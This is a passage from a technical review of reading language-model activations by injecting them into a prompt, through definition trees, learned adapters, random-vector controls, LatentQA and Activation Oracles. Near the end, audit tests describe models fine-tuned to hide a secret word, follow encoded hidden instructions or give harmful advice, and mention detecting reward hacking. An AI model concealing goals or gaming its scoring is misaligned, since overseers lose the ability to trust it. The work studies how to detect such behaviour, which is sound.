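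Changing "word" to "concept" or "number" in the prompt also altered the explanations slightly at higher strengths. Wording matters when researchers compare studies, because one method's name can cover several prompts. The original SelfIE prompt is a request to summarize a message. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses SelfIE as an untrained baseline but prompts for the meaning of a word, with one wording for base models and another, "Briefly define the word", for models trained to follow instructions. A low score for this baseline may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

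The commenter got his most striking result by adding more text. He took five to ten sentences that activate the "compile" feature, replaced the activating word with the placeholder, and injected the feature there. The model then named "compile" every time at strengths from 10 to 100. However, the sentences gave strong clues. In one, a company uses web beacons to "compile" information about its customers. A model could fill that gap from context, so the result needs to be compared with the model's output on the same sentences without the injection.

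He also found that injecting at earlier layers gave clearer and more direct explanations, but a feature from layer 6 or 12 then enters the network where it does not normally occur. He could not reproduce several of the study's more complex examples. A feature that the researchers had explained as "opposites" gave him references to the People's Republic of China, even in their own notebook. He suspected he might have loaded the wrong model. If so, a reading can also depend on which version of a model the researcher uses.

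### Definition trees

A single output shows only one path through the model's probabilities. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists* describes a tool that records many. It gives Gemma 2B the prompt "A typical definition of X would be", with the embedding of a rarely used token as X, and keeps the five most probable next tokens. It then extends each of these with its own five most probable next tokens, and so on. The tool ends a branch when its cumulative probability, the product of its tokens' probabilities, falls below a chosen cutoff.

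The published examples use a cutoff of 0.00063, so a branch in which every token had a probability of 0.2 would survive for four tokens and end at the fifth. For the circle vector, a tree could show, as a single sample could not, whether "all points at the same distance" is the dominant continuation or one of many, along with "a round shape" and "a group of people".

The tool sets the strength by the geometry of ordinary token embeddings. It rescales the feature v to length 3.8, roughly the distance of a typical Gemma 2B embedding from the average embedding μ, and adds it to that average:

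$$e = \mu + 3.8\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result lies about as far from the average as a real token would. The tool gave nothing useful without the average. Some features still needed a larger multiplier, and some worked better with the decoder's direction than with the encoder's, which the autoencoder uses to detect the feature.

In the good example, a layer 12 feature responded to the general notion of mental images and insights, and the main branches of the tree matched it. The poor example was a layer 6 feature for short statements and brief remarks. Its tree had only limited relevance, and changing the settings did not help. A commenter thought better of this tree because its top branches were about short stories and speeches. He thought the rest were stock phrases, such as "a group of people who are", and suggested filtering them out. A researcher could do this by building trees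 for many random points and removing the branches that recur.

The same tool has a second method that suits features like "Char". It ranks vocabulary tokens by how close their embeddings are to the feature, and corrects for tokens near the average embedding, which would otherwise appear in every list. The model generates no text, so it cannot produce a made-up definition. But the list doesn't account for context, so it cannot show, for example, that a feature responds to "94" only where the number is a year.

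### Learning a scale and an offset

The strength and the offset in the tree tool are fixed by hand. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, learned both from examples and left the model itself unchanged. Their adapter is a small function that transforms a vector h before the injection:

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

Here α is a single number and b is a vector with as many dimensions as h, so f has 4,097 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. During training, the researchers rescaled each vector to length 1, injected f(h) in place of the placeholder's embedding, and measured how well the model predicted a known label for the vector. They then adjusted α and b to improve the prediction. Injecting at the embedding also prevents the original placeholder token from affecting the answer, because no layer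 processes it.

The training data came from SAE features with automatic labels, including 45,418 from an autoencoder released by the company Goodfire, and from concept vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics. The researchers obtained each concept vector from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the topic, then subtracted the average over all topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 17 descriptions of each topic.

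They compared adapters of different sizes on another set of SAE features, called Llama Scope. A lower validation loss means that the model predicted the labels of unseen features better:

| Adapter | Parameters | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scale only | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scale and offset | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scale, offset and a rank-64 matrix | about 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full-rank matrix and offset | about 16.8 million | 1.743 |

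Learning the best single strength helped only a little, whereas the offset accounted for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement. The offset is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about any particular feature. But it can make the model write in the style of the labels, which lowers the loss whether or not the content is correct.

Pepper and colleagues separated style from content by training an adapter on labels written entirely in capitals and then varying the injection strength. All the outputs were in capitals at strength 0.5, but only 1.4% were at 5.5. Accuracy was highest at 2.1. When the vector is weak, the offset dominates and the model writes a general label in the trained style. As the vector gets stronger, it overwhelms the offset and the style breaks down.

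#### Why the largest adapter overfits

A full-rank adapter replaces α with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which can treat every direction differently. Its loss on SAE features fell to 0.64 for the training data but only to 1.743 for unseen features, so it had largely memorised which label belonged to which vector. The features span nearly the whole space, which lets the matrix store separate answers.

The Wikipedia vectors are less spread out, with over 90% of their variance in about 200 dimensions. This leaves the matrix with fewer than a million effective parameters, and the full-rank adapter gave the best results. Each topic also had more labels than each SAE feature did, but this did not explain the difference. With one label per topic, the loss on unseen topics still fell throughout training, and with six labels per SAE feature, the adapter still overfitted.

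The full-rank adapter that did best on Wikipedia topics transferred badly to Llama Scope features. It scored 22.1% on them, below the 30.1% the model scored with no adapter. The adapter with only a scale and an offset scored 39.3% after the same training.

#### How accurate the learned readings are

These percentages are hit rates. The model writes short conversations to fit a candidate label, and the hit rate is the share in which the feature becomes active. Any activity above zero counts, so a feature that responds to many texts could have a high hit rate even with a poor label.

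On Llama-3.3-70B, the best adapter had a hit rate of 69.7%, compared with 48.1% for untrained injection and 50.0% for the automatic labels it was trained on. An adapter can surpass its training labels because errors in individual labels partly cancel out over thousands of examples. Every method had six candidates per feature, but the automatic labels' six were identical copies. Replacing the copies with five paraphrases raised the labels' hit rate to 60.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, the best adapter did no better than the paraphrased labels (38.9% against 39.1%).

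On Wikipedia topics, the full-rank adapter's description matched the correct topic more closely than any of the roughly 50,000 others in 93.7% of cases, compared with 1.3% without training. This result uses the best of six injection strengths, and the test topics came from the same collection as the training topics. Adapters trained on SAE features reached at most 8.7% on the same test.

One Goodfire feature, which responds to event-handling code, illustrates the effect on stability. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they picked it for its clarity.

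| Strength | Untrained reading | Hit rate | Reading with adapter | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a small hill or mound of earth | 0% | event listeners and callback functions in code | 100% |
| 2 | a device that detects and reports an event | 17% | code that defines an event handler or callback | 98% |
| 3 | a formal meeting or announcement | 3% | code that defines an event-handling function | 100% |

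Even with an adapter, the label still depends partly on injection strength. For another feature, strength 0.8 gave "Technical explanations of how software systems work", and strength 8.9 gave a label about embedded and operating systems. The broad label was good at separating existing texts that activate the feature from those that do not, but no conversation written from it activated the feature. The specific label was poor at separating existing texts, but conversations written from it did activate the feature. Both labels may be partly right, since a feature can respond strongly to one concept and weakly to a wider group of related concepts.

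A single adapter trained on features from all 32 layers had a slightly higher hit rate than 32 separate adapters (65.7% against 64.7%). This may be because directions keep much of their meaning from layer to layer. Pepper and colleagues also suggest that the offset may mainly act as a general instruction to write a label, which would work equally well for any layer.

### What to report with a reading

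A decoded definition is difficult to assess without the settings that produced it. Strength values need a reference point because they are not comparable between studies. Gemma 2B often worked best at strengths between 30 and 50, while the adapters used strengths of about 1 to 5 on vectors of length 1, which they then multiplied by a learned scale. The length of the injected vector relative to ordinary activations at the same layer would be easier to compare. A report should also name the layer the vector came from, the layer where it was injected, the exact prompt with its placeholder, and any learned offset.

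The number of samples can change the conclusion. Pepper and colleagues tested whether adapters could reveal an unspoken intermediate step, such as "Plato" in a question about where the author of *The Republic* was born. An adapter named the missing step for 91.0% of 500 questions, compared with 56.4% for untrained injection. But they generated 6,400 outputs per question, 10 samples at each of 32 layers and 20 token positions, and counted a question as a success if at least one output was correct. On questions where both methods succeeded, only 4.26% of the adapter's outputs named the step, compared with 0.38% for untrained injection. Low shares are expected, because some positions came before the model had enough information to identify the person. But a researcher who did not know the answer would still have had to pick it out from thousands of other descriptions.

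A report should give the share of settings that agree on a definition. Suppose a researcher injects the circle vector at ten strengths into two prompts and takes five samples for each combination. Of the 100 outputs, 62 mention a round shape, and 18 mention equal distance from a centre, all of them at strengths between 25 and 40 and with the same prompt. "Round" would then be a fairly stable reading and "equal distance" a fragile one, but a researcher who published only the best output would have presented "equal distance" as the result. The report should also break the share down by strength, since a wide range will include many values at which the method cannot work. High agreement shows only that a reading is stable, because a prompt that produced the same definition for every vector would score 100%.

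## Definitions produced by random and empty vectors

A researcher can inject vectors that have no assigned meaning to find out what a prompt produces by itself. mwatkins (2023) did this on a large scale in *Mapping the semantic void*, using GPT-J, the model from the attribute experiment. GPT-J wrote fluent definitions for random vectors, and some of the definitions described small round objects. A decoded text that mentions roundness is therefore weaker evidence about the circle vector than it seems.

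### Random points in the embedding space

GPT-J's 50,257 tokens each have an embedding of 4,096 numbers. About 95% of the embeddings lie at a distance of 0.9 to 1.1 from their average, the centroid, and nearly all the space around them belongs to no token. mwatkins chose random directions u of length 1 and built vectors of the form

$$e = \mu + r\,u$$

where μ is the centroid and r the distance from it. He put each vector in place of a token embedding in the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and let GPT-J complete the sentence.

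The distances ranged from 0.018 to about 22,000. The post describes 100 vectors at each of 112 distances, or 11,200 definitions, but elsewhere refers to 6,000 without explaining the difference. It describes the published data as 112 lists of 100 definitions, which supports the larger number.

The definitions changed with distance:

| Distance from the centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
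| 0.5 | "a person who is a member of a group" and variants |
| About 1, where most tokens lie | mostly group membership, with some definitions about authority, states of being or the ability to do something |
| About 2 to 200 | small things, often round, flat, pointed or yellowish-white; holes; pieces of metal, cloth or stone; animals and plants |
| Beyond about 500 | people in a group "united by some common characteristic" |

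The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10, well beyond the region of ordinary tokens. They included "a small round hole" and "a small flat round yellowish-white piece of metal". Both came from vectors that mwatkins had drawn at random. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so these vectors are very unlikely to have pointed strongly towards a representation of roundness.

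The vectors still affected the text. In his follow-up work, mwatkins had the model choose its most probable token at every step, so with a fixed prompt, any difference between two definitions must come from the vectors. If a researcher replaces the "circle" activation with the one for "square", the new definition has to describe a square correctly. A change alone is poor evidence of what the activation encodes, because two random vectors can also produce different definitions.

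The random points most relevant for comparison with real words are those at the same distance as the tokens. In a later sample of 1,000 such points, 62.9% of the definitions were about membership, 13.4% were about being able to do something, 10.5% began with "to make" and 6.9% described states of being.

The frequencies of the themes in the main experiment are less certain. mwatkins counted a theme by searching the definitions for strings such as "round" and "circular". A plain search for "round" also finds "ground" and "surrounded", which are likely in definitions about holes and lakes, so the counts may overstate how often GPT-J described something round. The quoted examples show that it sometimes did.

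### Moving a real word away from its embedding

mwatkins discovered the pattern while studying how GPT-J represents spelling. He had found a direction in the embedding space associated with words that begin with H, and he subtracted increasing multiples k of it from the embedding of " hatred" (the space is part of the token):

| k | GPT-J's definition |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility", in most cases "toward someone or something" |
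| 20 and 30 | "a feeling of hatred or hatred of someone or something" |
| 40 | "a person who is not a member of a particular group" |
| 60 | a period of time in which a person or thing is "in a state of being" |
| 80 | a period of time in which a person is "in a state of being in love" |
| 100 | a member of a group of people "who are not members of..." |

Pushing an embedding in a random direction had the same effect, so the loss of the letter H was not the cause. Random points near the tokens also produced the k = 80 definition, "to be in a state of being in love", and the definitions at k = 40 and k = 60 no longer had anything to do with emotion. A researcher who saw only the k = 80 definition could easily mistake it for a distorted reading of the original word, because love is an emotion and the opposite of hatred.

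Definitions of real words are much more stable when only the distance from the centroid changes. In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), mwatkins moved ten words along the line from the centroid through their embeddings. GPT-J defined " broccoli" as some kind of vegetable or plant at every distance he tested from about 0.53 to 145. Just below this range it wrote "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family", and above it the definitions were about groups with shared attitudes. Random directions rarely produce a specific definition at the distance of ordinary tokens, so this stability is good evidence that the direction of " broccoli" encodes the word. However, mwatkins had chosen ten words that GPT-J could already define well.

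Near the edges of the range, the definition can combine the word with the generic pattern. At distances between about 129 and 200, the model defined " Laos" as a member of the country's communist party. Between 185 and 300, it defined " purple" as a member of a group with "a distinctive color, pattern, or other physical feature". The text about a person in a group matches what random vectors produce, while the country or the colour probably comes from the injected vector. A researcher who accepts or rejects such a definition as a whole will misjudge it, because only part of it depends on the word.

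### A different prompt and an empty one

The generic definition also depends on the prompt. In the appendix to *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins repeated the experiment with the prompt "According to the dictionary, '…' means", using 50 random vectors at each of 18 distances. The original prompt had almost always produced the definition of a person who is not a member of a group. With the new prompt, about 90% of the definitions at a distance of 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'". When the prompt named the Oxford English Dictionary, 95% were "'to be' or 'to have'".

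Starting about 1.5 from the centroid, the definitions under the new prompts resembled the earlier ones, describing clergy, small pointed instruments and pieces of cloth. Far from the centroid, they became generic again. With the first new prompt, more than half of the outputs at distance 1,000 and more than three quarters at 10,000 defined a person as a member of something. Changing the prompt therefore changed the standard answer near the centroid but left most of the other themes in place.

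In *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), mwatkins prompted models for a typical definition of the empty string, a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them, using only ordinary tokens and no injected vector. GPT-J still defined it as a person who belongs to a group with a common characteristic. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, wrote "A person who is not a member of the clergy".

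When GPT-4 chose its words with some randomness, it also produced "a small, usually circular object" with a hole through it. Roundness and holes can therefore appear in definitions even when there is no vector to read. mwatkins had expected definitions of emptiness, silence or absence, and compared the model's behaviour to that of someone guessing at a word they cannot see or hear.

Some real tokens produce similar definitions. GPT-3 and GPT-J share a vocabulary that contains strings such as "inventoryQuantity", which were so rare in the training data that their embeddings probably changed little from their random starting values. GPT-3 defined "inventoryQuantity" as "a small, usually round, ornament, especially one on a garment". mwatkins could not inspect GPT-3's embeddings, so this is only indirect evidence that GPT-3's behaviour has the same cause as GPT-J's.

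### Fifteen other models

mwatkins then tested fifteen more base models: two versions of GPT-2, seven Pythia models, four OpenLLaMa models, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. He sampled 50 random points at each of a range of distances. Group membership was by far the most common theme across the models. Holes, small round things and pieces of wood or metal also recurred. For example, Mistral 7B defined one point as "a small, usually round, piece of food", and one of the OpenLLaMa models defined another as "a small, flat, round, or oval object, such as a coin".

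Far from the centroid, GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense and stray punctuation instead of generic definitions. These failures are easier to notice than a fluent sentence about a group. The usual distance of a token from the centroid also varies between models, from about 0.17 in Mistral 7B to 3.39 in the smallest GPT-2. A random vector at distance 1 is therefore much farther out than a typical token in Mistral 7B but much closer in than one in the smallest GPT-2, so the distances for GPT-J can't be used as a standard for other models.

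The post's selected examples for each theme show that the same wording recurs in many models. The post does not report how often each theme appears in each model, including how often a random vector in Mistral 7B produces a definition involving a round object. Its results also cannot serve as a baseline for the circle vector, because mwatkins replaced token embeddings before the first layer, while the circle vector is injected at layer 15.

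### Explanations for the generic definitions

Several readers suggested that the cause is layer normalisation, GPT-J's version of the rescaling step in Gemma. Leaving out some learned adjustments, it turns an activation x into

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \bar x}{\sigma(x)}$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the entries of x and σ(x) their standard deviation. Multiplying x by 100 leaves the result unchanged, so the first layer responds to the direction of the vector and hardly at all to its length.

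This can explain the uniform definitions near the centroid. The centroid is itself 1.718 away from the origin, and a random direction u is almost perpendicular to it. The cosine similarity between the injected vector and the centroid is therefore about

$$\frac{1.718}{\sqrt{1.718^2 + r^2}}$$

At r = 0.1 this is 0.998, so after normalisation the first layer receives almost the same input from every random vector. It falls to 0.86 at r = 1 and 0.17 at r = 10, so the inputs can differ more.

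The vectors at r = 10 and r = 10,000 have nearly the same direction, so the formula does not explain why the definitions become generic again far out. However, their lengths differ by a factor of about 1,000, and the residual stream keeps that length while later layers add to it. One commenter proposed that GPT-J loses the signal that marks which word it should define. On this account, an early attention step adds a marker to the placeholder's position, and a later step uses the marker to collect the information needed for the definition. The marker stays about the same size whatever the length of the injected vector. In an invented example, a marker of length 2 is as large as an embedding of length 2 but a thousandth as large as one of length 2,000. After normalisation, the marker added to the longer embedding is too small for the later step to detect, and the model continues as if there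 were no word to define.

The commenter had not checked this mechanism. A researcher could test it by measuring attention from the end of the prompt to the placeholder as the vector gets longer. Another commenter offered a related explanation for contradictory definitions such as "a thing that is not a thing", which appeared in several models. He suggested that when attention retrieves no information from the placeholder, the model may fall back on a simpler tendency to repeat earlier words. He predicted that the contradiction would disappear if the model were prevented from attending to the first "thing", but the post doesn't include this test.

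mwatkins concluded that the empty-string results rule out layer normalisation as the central cause, since that prompt contains no unusual embedding. This conclusion is too strong. The control shows that a model can write generic definitions without an unusual vector, but normalisation may still be one of the ways in which an injected vector loses its influence. The two cases could even have the same final step, in which the model finds nothing to define.

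Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. A commenter argued that this leads to long phrases in which each word is likely given the previous ones, even if the whole phrase is oddly specific. For example, "a person who is not a member of the Church" has few common continuations. When mwatkins gave GPT-4 this opening at temperature 0.5, over 30% of the outputs continued with the full name of the Mormon church and almost all the others with "of England".

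This account explains the specific endings better than the themes. GPT-4 still produced groups, holes and round objects at temperatures of 0.33 and 0.5. But the commenter predicted a much more representative set of definitions at temperature 1, and mwatkins did not report testing that. Frequency in the training data also seems insufficient as an explanation. mwatkins pointed out that the Catholic Church is far larger than the Church of England but appeared much less often in the definitions, and that he saw many references to communist parties but none to Democrats or Republicans.

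Stock dictionary phrasing probably explains part of the pattern. Noraset and colleagues labelled the structure of 680 dictionary definitions and found that most start with a general class and then add what sets the word apart, as in "a person who fights" for "brawler". This was true of 85% of the definitions from WordNet and 50% of those from an older dictionary. The class is sometimes as general as "one" or "that". "A person who is a member of a group" has the same structure, but its second half adds almost no information. A model that has no information about the word can still fill in this structure with common words.

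Their network also predicted definitions better when it could adjust, word by word, how much it relied on the defined word's vector. Perplexity fell from 56.4 to 50.9, which supports the idea that some parts of a definition depend on the vector much more than others. *Generating Definitions With Little to No Semantics* (2023) found that a later trained system could write fluent but often factually wrong definitions with little use of meaning. The system mostly split complex words into a base and an ending and matched the ending to one of a few dictionary patterns. This is only an analogy for injected activations, because they don't give the verbalizer a written word to split.

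### Norm-matched random vectors as a control

A researcher can measure how often uninformative vectors produce a given definition without knowing which explanation is right. Earlier work on probes and word vectors used random vectors as a baseline. *On the Learnability of Concepts* (2020) replaced the vectors for a large vocabulary with random ones and found that the random vectors predicted membership of meaningful word lists no better than chance. In *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models* (2020), however, a probe that received one fixed random vector per word did much better than random guessing. Although a fixed random vector has no built-in meaning, it still identifies its word, and the probe can learn from that. The control for a decoded definition should therefore use random vectors that the verbalizer has never seen paired with a word.

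Neither of these studies matched the length of the random vectors to that of real ones. For injection, the length matters, since the text may change with strength. If v is the circle vector, the researcher can draw a vector g with independent normally distributed entries and rescale it:

$$v_{\mathrm{rand}} = \lVert v \rVert\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The random vector has the same length as v but a random direction. The prompt, layer, injection strength and temperature must all stay the same. In GPT-J, definitions of round objects were typical at distances of 2 to 200 from the centroid and rare near it, so a control at one strength is weak evidence about outputs at another.

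Matching the length may not be enough, because real activations often share a large common component. In GPT-J, the average embedding has a length of 1.718, compared with about 2 for a typical token. A random vector drawn around the origin lacks this component and may be much more unusual than a real one. The researcher can instead keep the average activation μ at that layer and replace only the difference from it:

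$$v_{\mathrm{rand}} = \mu + \lVert v - \mu \rVert\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

This is the construction mwatkins used for embeddings, with the distance set by the vector under study. A concept vector already has an average subtracted from it, so the first formula works if the researcher adds the vector to the existing activation.

Activations for unrelated words, such as "lamp" and "river", are a harder test because they lie in the model's normal range. An empty placeholder and the average activation are also useful controls, but each gives only one output at temperature zero. Tests in which a model must report an injection need similar controls to count false alarms.

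### A likelihood ratio for the circle vector

Suppose a researcher injects the circle vector and samples 20 definitions, then injects 100 norm-matched random vectors into the same prompt and samples one definition from each. All the counts here are invented. The likelihood ratio compares how often an output appears under two hypotheses:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P(\text{output} \mid \text{the vector is about circles})}{P(\text{output} \mid \text{the vector is empty})}$$

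The circle samples estimate the first probability and the random vectors the second.

| Output | Circle vector | Random vectors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions roundness | 18 of 20 | 12 of 100 | 7.5 |
| Gives the equal-distance definition | 16 of 20 | 0 of 100 | about 79 |

The first ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.12. If the researcher initially considered both hypotheses equally likely, one output that mentions roundness would raise the probability of "about circles" from 50% to about 88%. Without the control, 18 mentions in 20 samples might have seemed almost conclusive.

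For the second row, dividing by zero would give an infinite ratio, although 100 random vectors cannot prove that the definition never occurs by chance. Adding one to the number of outputs with the definition and one to the number without it gives

$$\frac{(16+1)/(20+2)}{(0+1)/(100+2)} = \frac{0.773}{0.0098} \approx 79$$

The value depends heavily on this correction. Adding one half instead of one would give about 159. Seeing no cases in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which would make the ratio only about 27. All these ratios are evidence for "about circles" over "empty", but estimating the strength of that evidence would require more random vectors.

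Multiplying the ratio by itself for each of the 20 samples would overstate the evidence, because the samples all come from one vector and would be identical at temperature zero. Activations from 20 different sentences about circles would give better evidence about circle activations in general. Multiplying the two rows' ratios together would also overstate the evidence, because a definition by equal distance already implies a round shape.

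The choice of what to count can also distort the result. A researcher who picks the most striking theme after reading the outputs will usually find one that is rare among the controls. It is safer to fix the categories in advance and have someone judge all 120 definitions without knowing which vector produced them. The judge should go by meaning, because a text search for "round" would also match "a hole in the ground".

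A high ratio is evidence against only the hypothesis in the denominator. If 30 of 100 activations for unrelated words led to a mention of roundness, using them as the comparison would lower the first ratio from 7.5 to 3. The comparison with random vectors also cannot determine whether the circle vector encodes the defining property or only the identity of the word. Suppose typing "circle" into the prompt, with no injection, leads to the equal-distance definition in 17 of 20 samples. A vector that encodes only the word should then produce it about 85% of the time. Even if a vector that encodes the defining property produced it every time, the ratio between these two hypotheses would be only 1/0.85, or about 1.2.

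## Models trained to describe activations, and whose knowledge they report

Without training, a verbalizer's answers depend heavily on injection strength and wording, probably in part because the task is new to it. Researchers can fine-tune the verbalizer on many activations paired with questions and answers. This makes its answers more accurate but doesn't ensure that they report something the studied model computed. For example, a trained verbalizer asked for the shape's defining property might get only the word "circle" from the circle vector and supply the definition from its own knowledge.

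### LatentQA

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. To build the training data, they put an instruction before an ordinary request. For example, they might tell the studied model to imagine it is a pirate, then ask what colour the sky is. It replies "It be blue, matey". The matching question is how the assistant will speak, and the answer is "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview generated the instructions, expanded them into dialogues and wrote the questions and answers. The dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information supplied in the prompt.

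The researchers ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these dialogues and recorded its activations at layer 15. They injected them at the first layer of a copy of the same model, followed by the question, and adjusted the copy to make the correct answer more probable. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t})$$

where H stands for the injected activations, q for the question and $a_t$ for the t-th token of the answer. Injecting at the first layer leaves the verbalizer nearly all its layers for interpreting the activations.

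In this set-up, the verbalizer could take a shortcut by reading the instruction's words directly from the activations at those words. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes withheld these activations and supplied only those from the later request. The verbalizer could still learn the task, since attention carries information about the instruction forward to later tokens.

However, withholding them does not rule out the instruction's text as a source. An activation at "sky" may still encode that the prompt mentioned a pirate. The training answers also describe the dialogue, and o1-preview wrote them without seeing any activations. A verbalizer can therefore reduce its loss by recovering the text and answering as any reader would.

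The same question affects the main test. The researchers told the studied model to pretend to be a famous person and gave the verbalizer only the activations from the user's messages. GPT-4 then matched the verbalizer's answers to a list of 25 people. The easy list mixed fictional characters, scientists and politicians, and the hard list contained only scientists. When GPT-4 read the whole visible dialogue instead, the verbalizer beat it by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one. The verbalizer beat SelfIE by 76 and 77.3 points. But the hidden instruction named the person, and the activations came after it, so the verbalizer may have recovered a name that GPT-4 never saw.

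Pan and colleagues also repeated the attribute experiment from the Patchscopes work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. Their verbalizer was on average 38.2 points more accurate than an untrained Patchscope and 32.2 points more accurate than a linear probe. They took the probe's figures from the earlier work, which measured them on GPT-J, so the second comparison uses results from two different studied models.

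They acknowledge that the verbalizer may hallucinate, because no one has a true record of what an activation means. They defend it by showing that it can also steer the studied model. A researcher writes a question and a desired answer, calculates how the activations would have to change to make that answer more likely, and adjusts the studied model's weights accordingly. After steering towards "an unbiased person", the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 60.9% of sentence pairs, down from 64.3%. This is evidence that the verbalizer responds to directions that affect the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that any particular answer is correct, since a change in behaviour can have several causes.

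### Activation Oracles

*Activation Oracles* extends this training to a wider mix of tasks, in the hope that the verbalizer will answer questions unlike those it has practised. For three open models, the researchers add each vector v to the placeholder's activation h after the second layer:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as h. This removes the need to choose an injection strength, but it also discards any information in the length of v. The researchers chose addition because replacement made the placeholder activations grow by a factor of 100,000 during training.

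The training set has about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the verbalizer has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | answers from the LatentQA data about the assistant's instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | a yes or no, for example on whether a text is positive |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | the words before or after the activations |

Context prediction needs no labels, so it can use any collection of text, and it trains the verbalizer directly to recover text from activations. Including it in the training data improved most test results for Qwen3-8B, with the total held at 400,000 examples.

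The main tests are audits, in which a researcher looks for something a fine-tuned model has learned but does not reveal. The oracles had trained only on activations from the original models. In the Taboo test, each of 20 fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT gives hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. An oracle that always gave the same answer would score about 5% if the 20 words all differ. The prompt did not contain the word, so at least some of the correct answers must have depended on information in the activations.

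In another test, Llama-3.3-70B receives a hidden instruction in encoded form and follows it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, against 52% for the best earlier internal method. This is weaker evidence about the model's own knowledge because the instruction comes from the prompt. Anthropic notes in a summary of the work that ordinary prompting could make the model reveal the instruction, and this was the only audit where an oracle was neither the best method nor tied for best.

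A third group of models had learned whether the user was male or female. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions identified the gender in 91% of cases with the best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but in only 65% with the second-best. Guessing would be right about half the time, so much of the oracle's apparent success depended on the learning rate.

The remaining audit used models fine-tuned to give harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the oracle the difference. A separate agent based on GPT-5 used the oracle's descriptions to guess what had changed. It scored about 2 out of 5, as did the best existing method for comparing models. A score of 2 means the agent identified the general topic, such as finance, but not that the advice was harmful.

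The oracles' guesses are often wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that they may be too expressive. For example, a studied model might encode several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that inference from the same facts and appear to report an inference that the studied model never made. Similarly, if the circle vector encodes "round", "geometry" and "compass", the oracle could combine them into a definition that the vector doesn't encode.

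*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems of current oracles and tries to reduce both with a new set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and stronger injections. The resulting oracle scored higher overall and gave less vague answers. The new conversations contributed most to the improvement.

Training data can also help an oracle with one topic and harm it on another. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a negative one. Replacing one data mix with another raised the AUROC from 0.808 to 0.950 for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. The same change lowered the average over five tests from 0.849 to 0.817. An oracle's failure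 to mention a concept may therefore be due to its training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether an activation contains a concept from whether the oracle can put it into words.

### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which is information about the studied model's internals that its input text alone does not provide. In the 2026 version of their study, they first repeated six attribute tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, using each as both the studied model and the verbalizer. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, with no injection. If the tasks required privileged information, this baseline should have done worse than the verbalizer.

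They then tested whether the activations contain enough text to support the same answers. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a passage from its activations. It reconstructed the texts of the attribute task from layer 15, and an ordinary Llama model answered from the reconstructions alone. The results for Llama, in per cent, were almost the same with all three sources:

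| Question | Trained verbalizer with activations | Original text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Food's country of origin | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's company | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The original-text baseline also outperformed the trained verbalizer with Ministral, averaging 68% against 61%. A high score on these tasks is therefore poor evidence that a verbalizer has extracted anything beyond the input.

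The results behind these averages varied by question. Llama's verbalizer did significantly better than the text baseline on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. Li and colleagues state that answers from reconstructed text were always better when both methods used only layer 15, but their figures for athletes contradict this. The verbalizer identified the athlete's position in 68% of cases, compared with 58% from reconstructed text, and the sport in 83%, compared with 76%. The studied model may have added information that gave the verbalizer this advantage. The scoring may also have contributed, because it required the answer within 20 tokens, which favoured a verbalizer trained to answer briefly.

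These results came from all the activations in a passage, whereas the circle vector is a single activation. Reconstructions from one activation were less accurate. Answers based on the better of two reconstruction models averaged about 31%, compared with 38% for an untrained Patchscope that had one attempt at each layer of the verbalizer. The Patchscope averaged about 10% when it had only one attempt, using layer 15.

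The reconstruction experiment shows that the answer can be obtained by recovering the text, but not that the verbalizer obtains it this way, because a different model performed the reconstruction. A verbalizer could also combine some recovered text with something the studied model had inferred.

### Facts that only the studied model knows

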